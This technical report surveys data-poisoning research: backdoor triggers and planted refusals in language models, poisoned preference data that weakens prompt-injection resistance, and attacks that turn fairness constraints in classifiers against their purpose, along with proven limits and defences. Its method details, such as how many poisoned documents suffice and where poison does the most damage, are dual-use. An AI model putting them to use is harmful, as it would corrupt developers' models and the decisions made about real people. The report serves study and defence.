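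Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each consisting of a short ordinary passage, a trigger and a string of random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models.

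In this experiment, Souly and colleagues planted gibberish rather than refusals, partly because they could measure gibberish without any further training. In separate tests, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, which is the opposite of planting a refusal. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. On the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

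If the same is true of refusals, the attack on the medical chatbot depends on the number of poisoned examples in the adapter's data, about 100, rather than on their 1% share. An attacker could then mix the same 100 examples into a much larger dataset with a similar effect. This is less certain for SAI than for a backdoor, because a backdoor's trigger is fixed, while people can ask about a group in many different ways. In Al Mamun and colleagues' results, narrow targets needed about 20 examples to reach refusal rates that took 200 examples for broad targets.

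Planting refusals through public web pages would probably be harder than the figure of 250 suggests. After a model trains on web text, its developer trains it to give helpful answers to harmless requests, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors survive realistic training of this kind, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. In one of their experiments, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened slowly as the model trained on clean text.

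Planted refusals can outlast some later training. Al Mamun and colleagues took a poisoned Llama 2 model that refused about 90% of questions about its targets and trained it on 1,000 harmless examples about cricket. After 150 passes, it still refused between 19% and 27% of the questions, depending on the target. Training the model to answer questions about the targeted group would presumably remove more of the refusals, but the developer would have to know which group was targeted.

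The models in these refusal experiments are old. Al Mamun and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon, which date from 2023. The newest model, Llama 3.1 8B, is from 2024 and was about as vulnerable as Llama 2. This doesn't suggest that newer models resist better, but both models are small. GPT-4o mostly resisted Zhang and colleagues' attack, though they tried only 10 or 20 examples. Testing a few hundred contrast examples on a current commercial model would be more informative.

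### Poisoned preferences

Developers also train models on preferences. In a common method called direct preference optimisation, each example contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. An attacker could add examples that pair a harmless prompt with a refusal as the preferred answer and a helpful reply as the rejected one.

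*Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024) uses this route to make models more vulnerable to prompt injection, rather than to plant refusals. The researchers added poisoned examples equal to 10% of the original data, or about 17,000 for the larger of their two datasets. Few outsiders could add that many examples to a company's private collection, but someone who publishes a preference dataset for others to download could include them. The experiment shows that poisoned preferences can change how a model responds to untrusted text, but it didn't measure how many examples an attacker would need to plant a refusal.

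### Warnings that stop a model from learning

Adding safety language to training data may also keep a model from learning what the data contains. *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes this as a way for people to protect their writing from companies that train on it without permission. Aphyr had a similar motive for using a test string to keep Claude away from a blog.

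They had GPT-5.1 write stern one-sentence warnings about safety and risk, then put a randomly chosen one in front of each question in a training set, leaving the answers unchanged. They trained Llama 3 8B on this data and tested it on questions without warnings. The table shows how many it answered correctly, as judged by GPT-5.1.

| Question set | After training on ordinary data | After training on data with warnings |
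|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.4% | 38.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 61.0% | 41.5% |
| FreshQA | 39.7% | 4.0% |
| SimpleQuestions | 55.3% | 26.5% |

A model trained on the altered data didn't always refuse. When asked where the film *Torpedo Bay* was shot, it described an invented New Zealand drama. Older methods, which make small changes to the wording, barely affected what the model learned.

Zhang and Sun think the warnings activate the parts of the model that handle safety, and that these parts then interfere with learning. They found layers that had almost no effect on ordinary answers in a normally trained model but a clear effect in one that had trained on the warnings. When they moved those layers into the normal model, it failed on the same questions. This result shows where the damage is, but not that those layers are involved in safety.

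One of their own results fits this explanation poorly. They repeated the experiment with a version of Llama 3 that received safety training only after it was trained on the altered data. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA still fell, from 56.5% to 29.1%. The model may instead have learned to give the right answers only after a warning, which the test questions lacked. Adding the warnings to the test questions would check this. Training with neutral sentences of the same length instead of warnings would show whether the safety language matters.

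Zhang and Sun acknowledge that someone could use the method for sabotage. They put a warning in front of every training question, so their experiments don't show whether a few warnings would be enough, and a saboteur might need a lot of access. Paraphrasing the data didn't restore learning in their experiments, but a paraphrase that preserves the meaning would normally preserve the warning too. A developer who noticed the pattern could delete the first sentence of each question.

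## Poisoned data that turns a fairness constraint against its purpose

An attacker who plants refusals in a language model has to train it to treat a group badly. A classifier with a fairness constraint may need less training of this kind, because the constraint already makes it respond to differences between groups, including differences that exist only in false records. An attacker can use such records to make the classifier less accurate, less fair, or both.

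### Why poison goes into the smallest group

Without a fairness constraint, training usually counts every record equally, so ten bad records among 1,000 seldom change much. A constraint that equalises rates between groups gives records in small groups far more influence. One record moves the measured acceptance rate by about 0.2 percentage points in a group with 450 qualified members, but by about 5 points in a group with 20. An attacker therefore gets the most effect from each poisoned record by putting it in the smaller group.

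Suppose a lender trains a classifier on 1,000 people. The majority group has 900 members, 450 of them qualified, and the minority group has 100 members, 20 of them qualified. One feature is "yes" for every qualified person and "no" for everyone else. The best classifier accepts everyone with a "yes" and rejects everyone with a "no". It makes no mistakes and satisfies equal opportunity, since it accepts every qualified person in both groups.

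An attacker now adds ten records of minority members who lack the feature but are labeled "qualified". These records don't change the decisions of an unconstrained classifier. Among minority members without the feature, 80 records are labeled "unqualified" and ten "qualified", so rejecting them all is still the best choice, and the classifier still judges all 1,000 real people correctly.

Under equal opportunity, that classifier is no longer allowed. The records now show 30 qualified minority members, of whom it accepts 20, or 67%, compared with 100% in the majority. The training procedure can close this gap in two ways:

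| Response | Real people misjudged | Effect on real people |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the majority's rate to 67% | 150 | A third of qualified majority members lose their loans |
| Raise the minority's rate to 100% | 80 | All 80 unqualified minority members get loans |

Raising the minority's rate means accepting the ten false records, and also the 80 real people who lack the feature, because nothing distinguishes them from the false records. Mixing the two responses gives between 80 and 150 mistakes. Poison equal to 1% of the data therefore causes errors on at least 8% of real people.

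Either response also makes the classifier unfair to real people, and the poisoned records hide this. Lowering the majority's rate creates a true equal opportunity gap of 33 points. Raising the minority's rate keeps equal opportunity but completely fails equalized odds, because the lender accepts every unqualified member of the minority and no unqualified members of the majority. The loans don't help those 80 people, who can't repay them.

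The same ten records would have almost no effect in the majority group. They would lower its measured rate to 98%, and the procedure could match that by rejecting one qualified minority member a little under half the time.

A looser constraint would also limit the damage. If the lender allowed a gap of 10 points, the procedure could accept a random 70% of the minority members without the feature and make 56 mistakes instead of 80. The damage would be much worse if the classifier weren't given each person's group. It could then satisfy the constraint exactly only by accepting people with and without the feature at the same rate. The most accurate way to do that is to reject everyone, which makes 470 mistakes.

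Real data usually has many features, so a training procedure may satisfy the constraint in ways that lose less accuracy. Experiments are needed to measure how much damage an attacker can do in practice.

### Attacks on accuracy through the constraint

In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers trained under equalized odds on two standard datasets. COMPAS contains records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will be rearrested within two years. Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The groups compared were black and white people in COMPAS, and men and women in Adult.

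A weaker attacker could only choose which real records to add, while a stronger one could also change their labels. Both built up the poison one record at a time. At each step, a program gave every candidate record a score:

score = ε × (model's loss on the record) + λ × (gap between groups if all the poison were copies of the record)

Here ε is the ratio of poisoned data to clean data, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives the gap. The program repeatedly added the highest-scoring record and adjusted its model slightly. A record scores high when the model gets it wrong and it makes the groups look unequal, like the ten false records in the lending example.

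The table shows accuracy on clean test data when the attacker added poison equal to 10% of the clean data. Each figure comes from the most damaging version of the attack.

| Data and attack | No constraint | Gap of up to 10 points allowed | Gap of up to 1 point allowed | No gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no poison | 93.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| COMPAS, chosen records | 87.6% | 80.6% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
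| COMPAS, chosen records and labels | 84.8% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 68.3% |
| Adult, no poison | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| Adult, chosen records | 94.0% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| Adult, chosen records and labels | 89.3% | 85.5% | 80.9% | 81.1% |

The constrained classifiers lost more accuracy than the unconstrained ones in every case. The worst results on Adult are no better than the roughly 81% a classifier would score by giving everyone the same answer, although the drops in accuracy there look modest.

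Chang and colleagues conclude that tighter fairness guarantees make a model easier to poison, and that exact fairness leads to the largest drop in accuracy. The first claim is consistent with the two middle columns, which come from the same training method. The second is doubtful because the exact classifier came from a different method, which adjusts a finished classifier's decisions, and on COMPAS it was already less accurate before the attack. When the attacker chose records, it also lost less accuracy (16.6 points) than the classifier with a 1-point tolerance (20.4 points).

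As the lending example suggests, the most effective attack on COMPAS chose mostly members of the smaller group with that group's rarer label. The clean training data had only about 150 such records, and the attacker added about 211. An unconstrained classifier fitted almost none of the poisoned records. The classifier with a 1-point tolerance fitted about 20% of them, and nearly 40% when the attacker doubled the poison. Its accuracy fell most for the larger group, as when the lender turns away qualified majority members.

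On the Adult dataset, the smallest subgroup in the attacker's pool had only enough records for poison equal to 7.7% of the clean data. Beyond that, the program had to choose from other subgroups, and the extra records did little additional harm.

An attacker may not need to know about the fairness constraint. With λ at zero, the program ignores fairness and becomes an earlier attack on ordinary classifiers. On COMPAS, that version did slightly more damage to the exact classifier than the fairness-aware version did. But when the attacker could only choose records, it did about 5 points less damage to the classifier with a 1-point tolerance.

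The experiment's design strengthened an attack that relied on choosing among real records. Chang and colleagues first removed the 40% of COMPAS records that were hardest for a preliminary model to classify, then put them in the attacker's pool, where they made up 80% of the total. The attacker was therefore adding the kind of record that the training data lacked. But adding hard records at random lowered the accuracy of the classifier with a 1-point tolerance only to 88.2%, so most of the damage came from choosing them well.

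### A dial between accuracy and fairness

An attack can also make a classifier less fair. Chang and colleagues measured the gap between groups on clean test data from COMPAS. Without poisoning, the gap was 21 points for an unconstrained classifier and 6 points for one trained to keep it within 1 point. After the attacker added chosen records to the training data, the constrained classifier still met its constraint on that data, but its gap on the clean test data rose to 37 points, larger than the unconstrained classifier's.

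An attacker can do this without much skill. Flipping the labels of randomly chosen records in the Adult dataset raised the gap for the same kind of classifier from 4 points to 24, about as much as the best targeted attack did.

Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, gave the attacker direct control over the aim. Their program chooses the records that maximise a weighted sum:

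α × (loss of accuracy) + (1 − α) × γ × (unfairness)

The attacker cares only about accuracy when α is 1 and only about unfairness when α is 0. The number γ puts the two quantities on the same scale. The attacker could choose records from real data, from a pool with some labels reversed, or from a pool with one yes-or-no feature changed in every record.

The table shows the results for COMPAS under equalized odds, with a tolerance of 7 points and poison equal to 10% of the clean data.

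| Attack | Aim | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.9% | 8.6 points |
| Choosing real records | Accuracy | 80.0% | 6.1 points |
| Choosing real records | Fairness | 83.3% | 16.4 points |
| Changing labels | Accuracy | 79.4% | 4.3 points |
| Changing labels | Fairness | 83.2% | 17.2 points |
| Changing features | Accuracy | 81.7% | 5.5 points |
| Changing features | Fairness | 90.4% | 21.5 points |

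The attacks on accuracy made the classifier slightly fairer, because it made more mistakes but spread them more evenly. A developer who monitored only the gap would see an improvement. The most worrying result is in the last row, where the gap more than doubled while accuracy fell by less than 5 points. A developer could easily attribute a fall of that size to a change in the applicants.

Smaller amounts of poison also worked. With the same tolerance, an attack aimed mostly at accuracy lowered it from 94.9% to 88.2% using 53 chosen records, equal to 2.5% of the clean data. Twice as many records lowered it to 82.1%. Choosing the records took seconds, while the older attacks that Van and colleagues tried for comparison took minutes to hours.

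These experiments give weaker support for the idea that tighter constraints are easier to poison. In one attack, Van and colleagues used chosen records to reduce the model's accuracy. When they lowered the tolerance from 12 points to 5, the accuracy loss rose only from 13.9 points to 15.2. Under demographic parity, the loss fell from 5.8 points to 4.6.

Demographic parity probably resists this attack better because it compares whole groups, while equalized odds compares smaller subgroups within them. In the lending example, the ten false records lower the minority's overall acceptance rate only from 20% to 18%, but they cut its rate among qualified people from 100% to 67%. False labels also can't directly affect a demographic parity constraint, which doesn't use labels, though they can still distort the rest of the training.

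Van and colleagues also report that classifiers under stricter demographic parity had smaller gaps after an attack, and conclude that they were less vulnerable. But those classifiers had smaller gaps to begin with. The feature-changing attack aimed at fairness added nearly as much to the gap at the strictest setting (6.4 points) as at the loosest (7.1 points). Each figure is an average of only five runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

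### Making an unfair classifier look fair

An attacker who wants a lender to discriminate can also change applicants' recorded group membership instead of their labels. In a variation on the lending example, suppose the features are less revealing, and the most accurate classifier accepts 405 of the 450 qualified majority members (90%) but only 10 of the 20 qualified minority members (50%). Equal opportunity rules this classifier out. The attacker then edits the records of nine of the ten rejected minority members to list them as majority members. The records now show acceptance rates of 91% for the minority (10 of 11) and 88% for the majority (405 of 459). With a small tolerance, the constraint allows the classifier again, and training selects it because it is still the most accurate.

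Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022), in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, proved how few changes this takes. Let p and q be the shares of all records that belong to qualified minority members whom the classifier rejects and accepts, and let r and s be the same shares for the majority. The smallest share of the data that an attacker must change to make the classifier look perfectly fair is:

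|ps − qr| / max(p + r, q + s)

In the example, this comes to 0.87% of the data, or just under nine records. The number grows with the true gap between the groups, because a more unfair classifier takes more records to disguise. It falls when the smaller group has fewer qualified people, so a small minority is again the easiest group to attack.

The proof assumes that the classifier doesn't use group membership as an input, that training always finds the best allowed classifier, and that the attacker knows everything and can edit any record. It also requires exact fairness, measured on the full population rather than a sample. A real attacker would have a harder job, although a lender that tolerated small deviations from exact fairness would make it easier.

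Like a jailbreak, this attack defeats the constraint, and the result is no worse than if the lender had used no constraint. But it also gives the lender false evidence of fairness, which could keep anyone from looking further.

### Creating discrimination where there is no constraint

Some attacks on fairness don't involve a constraint, so they fall outside this report's definition, but they show what an attacker can do to an ordinary classifier. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) describes a program that uses gradients to create disparities between groups. The program takes a record, reverses its label and adds it to the training data. It then calculates how a small change in each of the record's features would alter the retrained classifier, and adjusts the features to make the classifier reject more of one group and accept more of the other.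 It repeats this until further changes no longer widen the gap.

They tested the attack on 2,000 artificial records and on COMPAS, both with full access to the classifier and with only a substitute they trained on similar data. Both versions increased the disparity with a modest effect on accuracy. With the substitute, results on COMPAS became erratic once poison exceeded about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell enough for a developer to notice. Poison designed for logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier, also worked on several others but had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

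A general attack on accuracy harmed fairness much less in these tests. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) reports the same pattern, which fits what Van and colleagues found when they weighted their attack towards accuracy. A developer therefore can't rely on one measure to detect both kinds of attack.

*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, November 2025) describes an attack that needs no gradients, so it also works on classifiers such as decision trees, whose gradients an attacker can't calculate. The attacker wants the classifier to accept everyone in the advantaged group and reject everyone in the disadvantaged group. A program trains a substitute classifier and finds real records that the substitute classifies contrary to that goal, such as an accepted member of the disadvantaged group. It adds copies of these records to the training data with the label the attacker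 wants, then retrains the substitute and repeats.

Chan and Tong prove that, with unlimited poisoned data of a suitable kind, this strategy makes naive Bayes, a simple classifier, decide by group alone. The false records make group membership an ever stronger sign of the label and outweigh the evidence from other features.

Chan and Tong tested the attack on four kinds of classifier and three datasets, including COMPAS, with gender as the group. In their main results, half of the training records were poisoned. The equalized odds gap rose by 16 to 83 points, but accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points. They call the attack stealthy, which is hard to accept for most of these results. For logistic regression on COMPAS, it widened the gap by 77 points and lowered accuracy by 28, while an older attack widened the gap by 67 points and lowered accuracy by 13.

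The new attack's main advantage is that it works in more settings. On a decision tree trained on COMPAS, it added 78 points to the gap, while none of the older attacks increased it.

Chan and Tong left classifiers with fairness constraints to future work. A demographic parity constraint might protect against this attack, because it forbids the pattern that the false records introduce, but the same constraint could make another kind of poisoning easier. Their classifiers received gender as an input. Leaving it out might weaken the attack, unless other features reveal gender.

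### A defence that uses a small set of trusted records

None of these attack experiments tested a defence against poisoning. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested one against a simpler attack, which reversed the labels on 10% of the training data. The records all came from one group and were chosen to reduce accuracy as much as possible.

FR-Train trains a classifier against two other models. One predicts a person's group from the classifier's decision, and if it can't do better than chance, the groups' acceptance rates are equal. The other learns to distinguish the training records, paired with the classifier's decisions, from a small set of trusted records with their labels. If poisoned data has distorted the decisions, the second model can detect the difference, and training adjusts the classifier to remove it. Training also gives less weight to records that look unlike the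 trusted set.

The table compares accuracy with three existing fair methods and with ordinary logistic regression. The fair methods were designed to produce similar acceptance rates in both groups.

| Method | COMPAS, clean | COMPAS, poisoned | Adult, clean | Adult, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no constraint | 67.4% | 63.1% | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| Penalty for unequal decisions | 68.2% | 61.2% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
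| Reweighted records | 67.1% | 67.1% | 82.5% | 79.2% |
| One opponent that guesses the group | 68.0% | 57.0% | 76.7% | 56.3% |
| FR-Train | 67.6% | 67.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |

The fair methods were sometimes no more fragile than ordinary logistic regression. On COMPAS, reweighting lost nothing, and on Adult, the penalty method lost slightly less than logistic regression did. A fair method's fragility therefore depends heavily on how the developer enforces fairness and whether the attacker chooses poisoned data that exploits the constraint.

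FR-Train did well in this comparison, but the table somewhat overstates its performance. When Roh and colleagues repeated its runs on poisoned data with ten random starting points, its accuracy averaged 65.3% on COMPAS and 79.6% on Adult. Reweighting was more accurate on COMPAS and about as accurate on Adult, where FR-Train kept the groups' acceptance rates closer together than reweighting did.

Cleaning the data before applying a fairness method was unreliable. On artificial data, it lowered the penalty method's accuracy from 76.0% to 52.9%. On COMPAS, it raised accuracy but made the groups' acceptance rates much less equal.

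The trusted set can be small. Roh and colleagues used one that was 5% of the size of the training data and paid online workers to label it. For COMPAS, the workers had to guess from a person's file whether that person would reoffend, and they were right about as often as a trained classifier, which was 66% accurate. FR-Train performed only slightly better with the true labels than with the workers' guesses. But those guesses could reflect the workers' own prejudices, and the defence treats the set as clean.

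None of these studies tested FR-Train against poison designed to exploit a fairness constraint. A simpler precaution that might help is to check the smallest subgroup's records by hand, since the most effective poison goes there. In the lending example, a developer would check 30 records, ten of them false.

### How realistic the attacks are

Chang and colleagues, like Van and colleagues, assume that the attacker can read the clean training data and knows what kind of classifier the developer will train and under which fairness constraint. An employee or contractor is more likely to have this knowledge than an outsider. Chang and colleagues consider an insider who can influence which past cases enter the dataset or how people label them. Solans and colleagues also consider outsiders who give false answers to an online survey that a developer uses for training.

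An attacker's ability to add false records depends on the kind of label. A survey respondent can invent both the features and the label. A lender's label usually records whether someone repaid a loan, so an outsider who wanted to add a "qualified" record would have to get a loan and repay it, while an insider could edit the file.

Most of these studies used COMPAS, Adult or both, which are useful for comparing attacks and training methods under the same conditions but are a poor guide to how much a real organisation would lose. Logistic regression reaches only about 67% accuracy on the full COMPAS data, and always giving the more common answer scores 53%. The 20-point fall that Chang and colleagues found would take such a classifier below 53%, so it was possible only because they had removed the hard records. Roh and colleagues kept those records, and their fair methods lost between 0 and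 11 points on COMPAS, though to a different attack.

The labels are also imperfect stand-ins for what a fairness constraint should protect. COMPAS records whether the police rearrested someone, which depends on policing as well as conduct. If officers arrest members of one group more readily, the "clean" data contains wrong labels concentrated in that group even before an attack, and training a classifier to equalise error rates would mean measuring those rates against the wrong labels.

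## How much damage poison can do to a fair classifier

Experiments show how much damage particular attacks did to particular training methods, but the damage might be greater with a cleverer attack or smaller with a better method. Theorists instead prove limits on how much damage any attacker who controls a given share of the training data can do, and on how much of it any training method can prevent.

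### The malicious noise model

Many of these proofs use the malicious noise model, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. It starts with a clean sample of records. The attacker controls each record with the same probability, α, and can replace the controlled records with anything. The attacker knows the training method, the true population and every clean record, but can't choose which records to control. The developer sees only the resulting mix of clean and replaced records.

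Without a fairness constraint, the damage is roughly proportional to the amount of poison. If a fraction α of the training data is poisoned, the best error rate that any method can guarantee for a deterministic classifier is about α/(1 − α), a classic result that *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates. With 1% poison, that rate is about 1.01%.

A proper learner is a training method that must pick its classifier from a set fixed in advance, such as all rules that compare a weighted score with a threshold. A randomised classifier can use chance in its decisions, for example by accepting a certain kind of applicant 70% of the time.

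### Two populations that look the same

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that an attacker can sometimes make any proper learner both less accurate and less fair, however much data it has. Their proof uses two populations that become indistinguishable once the attacker has added poison. In a version with 10,000 loan applicants, 1,000 of them from a minority, the classifier sees each applicant's profile but not their group.

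| Profile | Applicants | In the first population | In the second population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,950 | Majority, qualified | Majority, qualified |
| B | 950 | Minority, unqualified | Minority, unqualified |
| C | 50 | Minority, qualified | Majority, unqualified |
| D | 50 | Majority, unqualified | Minority, qualified |

The learner can choose between two classifiers. Both accept profile A and reject profile B, but one accepts C and rejects D, while the other accepts D and rejects C. Each classifies everyone in one population correctly and misclassifies 100 people in the other.

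The attacker adds 100 records, half with profile C and half with profile D, and gives them the groups and labels from the other population. The learner then receives the same 10,100 records whichever population is real, so it must choose the wrong classifier at least half the time in one of the two. In the first population, the wrong classifier misclassifies 1% of applicants and accepts no one from the minority, which widens the demographic parity gap from 94.4 points to 100.

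If m is the minority's share of the population, the general result says that the attacker can force at least these losses:

extra errors = α / (1 − α), up to a limit of 2m(1 − m)

increase in the demographic parity gap = α / (2m(1 − m)(1 − α)), up to a limit of 1

The table gives both for 1% poison.

| Minority's share | Extra errors | Increase in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 5.6 points |
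| 1% | 1.0% | 51 points |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 100 points |

Poison reduces accuracy about as much with a fairness constraint as without one, so the special danger is to fairness. The accuracy loss guaranteed by the earlier theorem never exceeds α/(1 − α), which shrinks as α does. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) incorrectly describes this loss as constant however small α is. The increase in unfairness can stay constant, provided the minority is about as rare as the poison.

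Konstantinov and Lampert also proved that an attacker can widen the gap without reducing accuracy, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would see nothing wrong. If the minority makes up 10% of the data and poison makes up 1%, the gap can grow by at least 5 points. For equal opportunity, the damage depends on what share of all people are qualified minority members. If that share is 2%, as in the lending example with ten false records, 1% poison can widen the gap by at least 25 points in the worst case.

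### Training methods with guarantees

Some training methods come with a proven limit on the damage. One method that Konstantinov and Lampert analyse looks for a classifier that is close to the best on the poisoned records in both accuracy and fairness. Suppose some classifier on the list really is the best in both respects. With enough data, the method then loses at most 6α in accuracy and adds at most 4Δ to the demographic parity gap, where:

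Δ = 2α / (m/3 + α)

No method can do better than this one by more than constant factors, but those constants matter in practice. With a 10% minority and 0.01% of the data poisoned, the method loses at most 0.06 percentage points of accuracy and adds at most 2.4 points to the fairness gap. With 1% poisoned, the limit on the gap is above 100 points, so the limit guarantees nothing about fairness.

The method also requires the values of α and m. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest estimating them by having a trusted authority check a small random sample of the data.

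### How chance limits the loss of accuracy

Blum and colleagues require the classifier to satisfy the fairness constraint exactly on the poisoned records, so a tiny amount of poison can cause a very large loss. Suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and half of each group is qualified. Only two classifiers are available, a perfect one that accepts exactly the qualified applicants and one that rejects everyone.

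An attacker adds 100 false minority records that the perfect classifier accepts. The classifier's measured acceptance rate for the minority rises to 350 out of 600, or 58.3%, while the majority's stays at 50%. Demographic parity now rules out the perfect classifier, as it would have after even one false record. A proper learner then has to reject everyone, which misjudges half the applicants.

Blum and colleagues let the learner use a randomised classifier, which usually follows a classifier from the list but sometimes accepts or rejects at random, with different probabilities for each group. In the example, it can randomly reject one in seven of the minority applicants it would otherwise accept. This brings the minority's measured rate back to 50%, and only about 36 of the real applicants (0.36%) get the wrong decision.

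The damage is limited for groups of any size. If a group makes up a share r of the population, the poison can shift its measured acceptance rate by at most about α/r. This shift can be large when the group is small, but correcting it affects only that group, so the share of all people whose decisions change is at most about r × α/r = α. Blum and colleagues add up both groups and get an exact limit of 2α/(1 − α).

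The proof works by correcting the best fair classifier, but a real learner would have to find that classifier using poisoned data. This could add roughly another 2α to the loss, though the total would still be proportional to α. The proof also assumes plenty of data, a classifier that can use each person's group, and a list of candidate classifiers that includes at least one that is fair on clean data.

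The guarantee doesn't cover fairness to real people. In the example, the corrected classifier accepts 43% of real minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants. It looks fair only when the data includes the attacker's records.

Randomising decisions can reduce errors even without a fairness constraint. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that randomised classifiers can halve the best achievable error under malicious noise, to about 0.5% of decisions with 1% poison. For example, a learner that can't tell the two populations above apart can toss a coin for profiles C and D. It will then misjudge about 50 people in either population instead of risking 100.

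### Why equal opportunity is harder to protect

Under equal opportunity, the loss can be of order √α, which is much larger than α when α is small. Blum and colleagues prove that randomised classifiers can always keep the loss to this order, and that no classifier can do better in the worst case.

In the worst case, the attacker puts false "qualified" records in the minority, as in the earlier lending example. The minority's share of the population is √α, or 10% when α is 1%, and half of each group is qualified. The poison lowers a perfect classifier's measured acceptance rate for qualified minority members to about 83%.

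As before, the learner can either reject about 17% of qualified majority members, which misjudges 7.6% of all applicants, or accept every unqualified minority member, which misjudges 5%. Randomizing between the two only averages their losses, so it can't bring the loss below 5%.

The square root comes from the minority size at which the attacker does the most damage. Ignoring constant factors, the learner can either sacrifice accuracy in the minority, which adds up to r to the overall error, or adjust its predictions for the majority to match the distorted rate, which adds about α/r. It will take whichever option adds less error. Sacrificing accuracy in a very small minority adds little error, and poison hardly changes the measured rate of a large minority. The damage is greatest when both options add the same error, which happens when r is √α.

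| | 1% poison | 0.01% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Order α | 1% | 0.01% |
| Demographic parity: most that the corrected classifier can lose | 2.02% | 0.02% |
| Order √α | 10% | 1% |
| Equal opportunity: least that any classifier loses in the worst case | 5% | 0.5% |

Reducing the poison a hundredfold reduces the loss a hundredfold under demographic parity, but only tenfold under equal opportunity. Under equal opportunity, 100 poisoned records in a dataset of a million could therefore cause 5,000 wrong decisions per million.

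### Constraints that can fail completely

For some other constraints, the loss needn't shrink. Blum and colleagues give an example for equalized odds in which a minority is no larger than the attacker's share of the data. The attacker adds a copy of every minority record with the opposite label. No classifier can then accept minority members labelled "qualified" at a higher rate than those labelled "unqualified". Equalized odds forces the same failure on the majority, so if half the majority is qualified, the classifier misjudges half the majority.

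The same attack also works against predictive parity, which requires that accepted people be equally likely to be qualified in every group. Blum and colleagues also report constant losses for a constraint based on the error rate of the worst-served group.

Calibration is much safer. It applies to classifiers that give probabilities and requires, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 70% be qualified. The loss is at most of order α because the learner can adjust each group's scores separately, so poison in a small group damages only that group's scores. But if the constraint also requires both groups to receive each score equally often, the loss can again be constant.

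*Beyond Blackwell* (2026) shows by example that equalized odds can also fail with two groups of equal size. The classifier sees only a noisy signal of whether each person is qualified. If the noise affects only one group, only rules that ignore the signal satisfy equalized odds exactly. Spreading the same total noise evenly over both groups does not have this effect. The example models uneven data quality, which could arise without an attacker. If the classifier also knew each person's group, it could add matching noise to its decisions about the other group and keep much of its accuracy.

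### When the attacker chooses the records

*Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) considers a stronger attacker, who sees the whole dataset and chooses which records to change. The attacker can alter people's recorded group membership, as in Jo and colleagues' attack, which makes an unfair classifier look fair. The paper extends its guarantee to attackers who also change features and labels.

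The defence relies on a minimum, λ. Under demographic parity, λ is a known lower limit on the share of all people who both belong to a given group and are accepted by the best fair classifier. If the smallest group is 20% of the population and that classifier accepts half of its members, λ can be 10%. The training method rules out any classifier that accepts far fewer people from a group than this minimum, because a few altered records can completely change how fair such a classifier looks.

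If the attacker changes a share η of the records, the resulting classifier makes at most about 2η more errors than the best fair one. Unlike Blum and colleagues, Celis and colleagues also guarantee fairness on the true population. They measure it as the lowest group's acceptance rate divided by the highest group's, and the ratio falls short of its target, τ, by at most about:

8ητ / (λ − 2η)

With a target of 0.8 and λ at 10%, altering 0.01% of the records lowers the guaranteed ratio only to 0.794. Altering 1%, which counted as a small amount of poison in the experiments, lowers the ratio to zero, which again guarantees nothing.

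Celis and colleagues prove that some minimum of this kind is necessary and that their guarantees are close to the best possible. In tests on the COMPAS and Adult datasets, their method generally balanced accuracy and fairness about as well as existing methods or better, so it can be useful even where the proven guarantees are weak.

### Guarantees in other settings

*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends these guarantees from a single fixed dataset to systems that repeatedly choose an action and learn from the reward. Its method stays fair when an attacker corrupts the rewards, with a performance loss proportional to the total corruption. The paper also proves that no method with the same fairness guarantee can avoid this kind of loss.

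*Fairis* (2026) limits the influence of a malicious participant when several organisations train a model together. In one test with three participants and Taiwanese credit data, it reduced the attacker's weight in the shared model by 77%. The fairness gap for the honest participants still stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 under every method tested. The paper attributes this gap to imbalance in the data, which limiting an attacker's influence can't correct.

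### Whether the worst cases are realistic

These proofs allow for an attacker who knows everything and a population designed to be difficult, and a real developer might never face either. The constant losses under equalized odds are the least realistic, because they require a minority group as rare as the poisoned records. If 0.01% of a million records were poisoned, that group would be 100 people, and a developer could refuse to enforce an exact constraint on rates measured from so few people.

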